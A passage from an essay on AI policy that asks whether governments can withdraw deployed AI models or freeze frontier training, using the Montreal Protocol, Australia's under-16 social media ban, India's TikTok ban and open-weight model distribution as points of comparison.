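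The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about removing AI that people have relied on for years, though it strongly suggests that a government can remove a new model within hours if the model runs only on its developer's computers. Anthropic also warned that the standard behind the order, if applied to every company, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If Anthropic is right, a government that wanted such a halt could use that standard to impose one.

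### Children's accounts and refrigerators

Australia restricted social media after people had used it for well over a decade. Since December 10, 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. By mid-January, the platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the country's online safety regulator.

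That figure doesn't show how many children stopped using social media, because one child can have several accounts and open new ones with a false age. But the law's design fits the problem that Bursztyn and colleagues identified. A parent who takes Instagram away from one child leaves that child out, while a rule for the whole age group removes much of the reason to use it. Leaving adults' accounts alone also made the law easier to pass than a general ban would have been.

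The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) was much larger. By the 1970s, manufacturers around the world used these gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Rich countries had ended nearly all production by 1996, and poorer countries had done the same by 2010.

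Households kept their refrigerators, because manufacturers switched to other gases and old machines could run until they wore out. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. When some factories in eastern China apparently cheated in the 2010s, scientists detected the extra gas in the air.

Some of these advantages are missing for AI. Air sampling can't detect a secret training run. Scientists had found the ozone hole two years before the treaty, whereas researchers still disagree about whether AI will escape human control. The comparison is more encouraging when it comes to substitutes. Governments could end CFC production because people wanted cold food and didn't care which gas produced it. Similarly, most people who use AI want a translated letter or a working program, and an existing model can often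 supply it as well as a new one.

India's 2020 ban on TikTok supports the same point. The app had about 200 million users there, many of whom moved to similar services from Instagram and YouTube. Governments can withdraw a very popular product when people have an alternative, so the second premise is false for individual products. It is much more plausible for AI as a whole, which no government in these cases tried to remove.

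### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because customers never had a copy of the model. They sent requests to computers that the company controlled, and the company stopped answering them. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has copied the file can run it without an internet connection, alter it and pass it on.

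A government could order websites to remove the file and punish people for sharing it, but it would not know how many copies remained or where they were. Copies abroad would be beyond its jurisdiction, and the original developer has no way to switch any copy off.

The strongest open-weight models are harder to run than to store, because they may need dozens of linked AI chips. A government could therefore put pressure on the data centres that rent out these chips. This would hinder a business that openly offered such a model to thousands of customers. It would do less to stop a criminal group that rented chips under a false name, and it would not affect smaller models that run on a laptop.

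The second premise is strongest for published models, because publishing a model is the closest thing in AI to an irreversible act. But the premise applies to each model separately. Although a government can't recall the models that Meta or Moonshot has already published, it can still decide whether companies under its laws may publish the next one. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol was worthwhile even though CFCs already in the air stayed there for decades, because it stopped factories from adding more.

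### A freeze on training

Suppose that on January 1 every government banned the training of new frontier models and left existing ones running. A worldwide ban is unrealistic, but imagining one lets us ask whether using AI requires developing it further, without the complication of rivals who keep training new models.

If governments halted frontier AI development, a clinic's AI assistant would work exactly as it had before, and programmers and students would keep the same coding agents and tutors. Service might even become faster or cheaper, because laboratories could use their research chips to serve customers instead.

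Over time the models' knowledge would become outdated, though many can already look up recent events. Attackers would find new ways around the models' safeguards, and developers would need to make small changes to block them. The law would therefore have to allow repairs while forbidding improvements, and companies would be tempted to describe improvements as repairs. The models' abilities would also keep growing, since engineers could build better software around a model or let it spend longer on each problem.

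The June withdrawal was a small version of this freeze. For 19 days, most Anthropic customers lost access to the newest models, which was inconvenient, but they could still use the older ones at work.

Lock-in therefore gives a government little reason to allow new training. No hospital depends on a model that doesn't exist yet, so for users the next model is always at the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when control is easy. Developers, their investors and the companies that build data centres for them do depend on the next model, and many have signed long contracts that they can't cancel. Restricting training would cause them real losses, but those losses would come from bets on future models, not from the public's use of present ones.

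Most countries use AI without training frontier models, so they already separate use from development. A critic could answer that they can do this only because someone else trains the models. The models they will use in 2028 do depend on someone else's training, but it doesn't follow that a country must allow training at home, or that anyone must continue training to keep using the models of 2026.

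A freeze that everyone expected to end would also delay AI development by less than its length. Aschenbrenner argued in 2023 that companies would use a six-month pause to prepare a bigger training run for the day it ended. The computing power used for training has been growing fivefold a year, or about 2.2-fold every six months. If companies kept buying chips at that rate, the first run after the pause could be 2.2 times as large as the one it prevented, making up much of the lost time. They would have less reason to keep buying chips if the freeze had no end date.

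### Customers who pay for the next model

Even if using AI doesn't require further training, it helps pay for that training, as the clinics' subscriptions did in the imaginary country of eight million. On this view, a country that lets its firms buy AI is already supporting development, regardless of its laws on training.

Subscriptions do help fund frontier training, and a government that thinks such training could kill everyone should be uncomfortable about its ministries paying for them. But paying a company doesn't oblige a country to permit everything the company does with the money. In 2020 Denmark ended new licensing rounds for oil and gas in the North Sea, although Danes went on buying petrol from companies that look for oil elsewhere. The policy exposed Denmark to a charge of hypocrisy, but it was possible and coherent. A government could also reduce its contribution to frontier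 training by buying from firms that run open-weight models and don't train their own.

Existing AI services may also depend financially on continued development. Investors have paid for data centres because they expect much better models and much higher revenue. After a freeze, developers with similar models would compete mainly on price, and one with large fixed contracts might go bankrupt. Its customers could then lose a model that the law still allowed them to use. The model would still be valuable, so another company would probably buy it and continue the service. But a government planning a freeze would need to make sure of this beforehand, as banking regulators do when they arrange for another bank to take over a failing one.

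Customers also expect AI to improve. A software company may have designed a product that is too slow or unreliable today because it expects next year's model to fix it. A patient may hope for a drug that only a better model could help to find. A freeze would hurt these people, and that loss counts against waiting. But hoping for a better model is different from depending on an existing service, and the government never promised improvement. Many users would probably accept some delay, since a large majority of Americans prefer safety rules to faster development.

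Use and development could become harder to separate. Some companies already train new models partly on their customers' conversations, so users supply data as well as money. If a future model learned continuously from its work, every customer would help train it by using it, and a government could no longer freeze the model's abilities without limiting its use. But the leading models still come from training runs that are separate from their use, so a law can forbid new runs while the finished models stay in service.
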